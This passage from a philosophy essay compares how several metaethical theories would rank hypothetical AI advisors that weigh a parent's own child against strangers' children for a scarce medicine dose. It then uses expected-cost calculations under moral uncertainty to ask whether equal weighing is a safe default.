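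None of these views makes the weaker improvements unreasonable. But someone who recommends consistency to the ethical solipsist is already relying on a moral view, just as the impartialist is in recommending equal weights. Hardly anyone agrees with the solipsist, though, while many thoughtful people agree with the parent.

### Two AI judges

Suppose a parent asks two AI systems about the dose. Both have the same facts and take both children into account, and each answers consistently however the parent words the question. System A gives each child a weight of 1 and recommends giving the dose away. System B gives the parent's own child a weight of 2 and recommends keeping it.

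A realist can say that one system may be better than the other, but she can't tell which until she knows what parents owe their children. Further tests of the systems' knowledge or consistency won't help, since both would score the same. Korsgaard would object to System A's method, because it would add up the small gains of five children if the dose could be divided. But that objection doesn't show that System B is right about the parent, and it would also apply to a system that gave some gains double weight before adding them all up.

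Street could rank the systems only from the point of view of someone who values something. If neither system has values of its own, that point of view is presumably the parent's, and the ranking for Godwin would be the reverse of the ranking for Cottingham. A relativist would rank them by the norms of the parent's society. An expressivist can say that either system is better, but in doing so she takes a side in the moral dispute. Only Baier offers to rank them without first asking what parents owe, but his rules seem to permit either recommendation.

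A third system, System C, gives the dose to whichever child the parent mentions first. All five accounts can rank it below the other two for almost any user. A realist would call it unreliable, and Korsgaard would say that it ignores both children's claims. Street, the expressivist and the relativist could point out that practically no parent, and no society, thinks the order of names matters. Replacing System C with System A would be a real improvement, but so would replacing it with System B.

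### Equal weighing as the safe default

The developer might reply that somebody has to choose the weights, and that equal weighing seems the safe choice when nobody knows who is right, because it at least avoids favouritism. This is a claim about decisions under moral uncertainty, and a simple calculation can test it.

Suppose that wrongly favouring one's own child has a moral cost of 3, and wrongly failing one's own child has a cost of 6. Let *p* be the parent's credence, or degree of belief, that she ought to weigh the children equally. She gives the remaining credence, 1 − *p*, to the view that she owes the dose to her own child. The expected costs are:

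- giving the dose away: 6 × (1 − *p*)
- keeping the dose: 3 × *p*

The expected losses from giving the dose away and keeping it are equal when *p*, her confidence in equal weighing, is two-thirds. At 60 percent, the expected loss is 2.4 if she gives the dose away and 1.8 if she keeps it, so she should keep it even though she thinks the impartialist is probably right. At 70 percent, the expected loss is 1.8 if she gives it away and 2.1 if she keeps it, so she should give it away.

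The losses of 3 and 6 are stipulated, and they determine the answer. If we swapped them, equal weighing would be the better choice whenever her credence in impartialism was above one-third. An impartialist could say that 3 stands for the healthy years lost by choosing 5 over 8. But for a partialist, the number of years lost isn't what makes failing one's child bad, so there is no obvious way to put the 6 on the same scale.

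Philosophers disagree about whether such comparisons between moral theories make sense. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord think we can sometimes compare theories, and suggest that when we can't, we should rescale them so that each theory's rankings vary by the same amount (*Moral Uncertainty*, 2020). If we did this using only the two options here, both mistakes would be equally bad, and the threshold would be one-half. Equal weighing would then be no safer than favouring one's own child, and the parent should follow whichever view she found more likely.

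"Impartialism" also has to mean the strict view that forbids keeping the dose. Suppose the parent is 70 percent confident that all justified partiality rests on impartial grounds, but splits that confidence equally between Godwin's view and Hooker's. If Hooker's rules let her do either, neither choice is wrong on his view. Keeping the dose then has an expected wrongness of 0.35 × 3, or 1.05, while giving it away has an expected wrongness of 0.3 × 6, or 1.8. So she should keep it, even though she is fairly sure that impartialism in the broader sense is true.

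The figures change with the case. If the stranger's child stood to gain 50 years and the parent's own child 5, an impartialist might put the moral loss from favouritism at 45. Even if the loss from failing one's own child stayed at 6, equal weighing would be the better choice at any credence in impartialism above 6/51, or about 12 percent. And when the pharmacist has to decide who gets the hospital's dose, few partialists think she owes it to her own child, so equal weighing carries almost no moral risk. It is a safe default for a system that helps to run the hospital's pharmacy, but it could be a serious mistake when a parent asks about medicine of her own.
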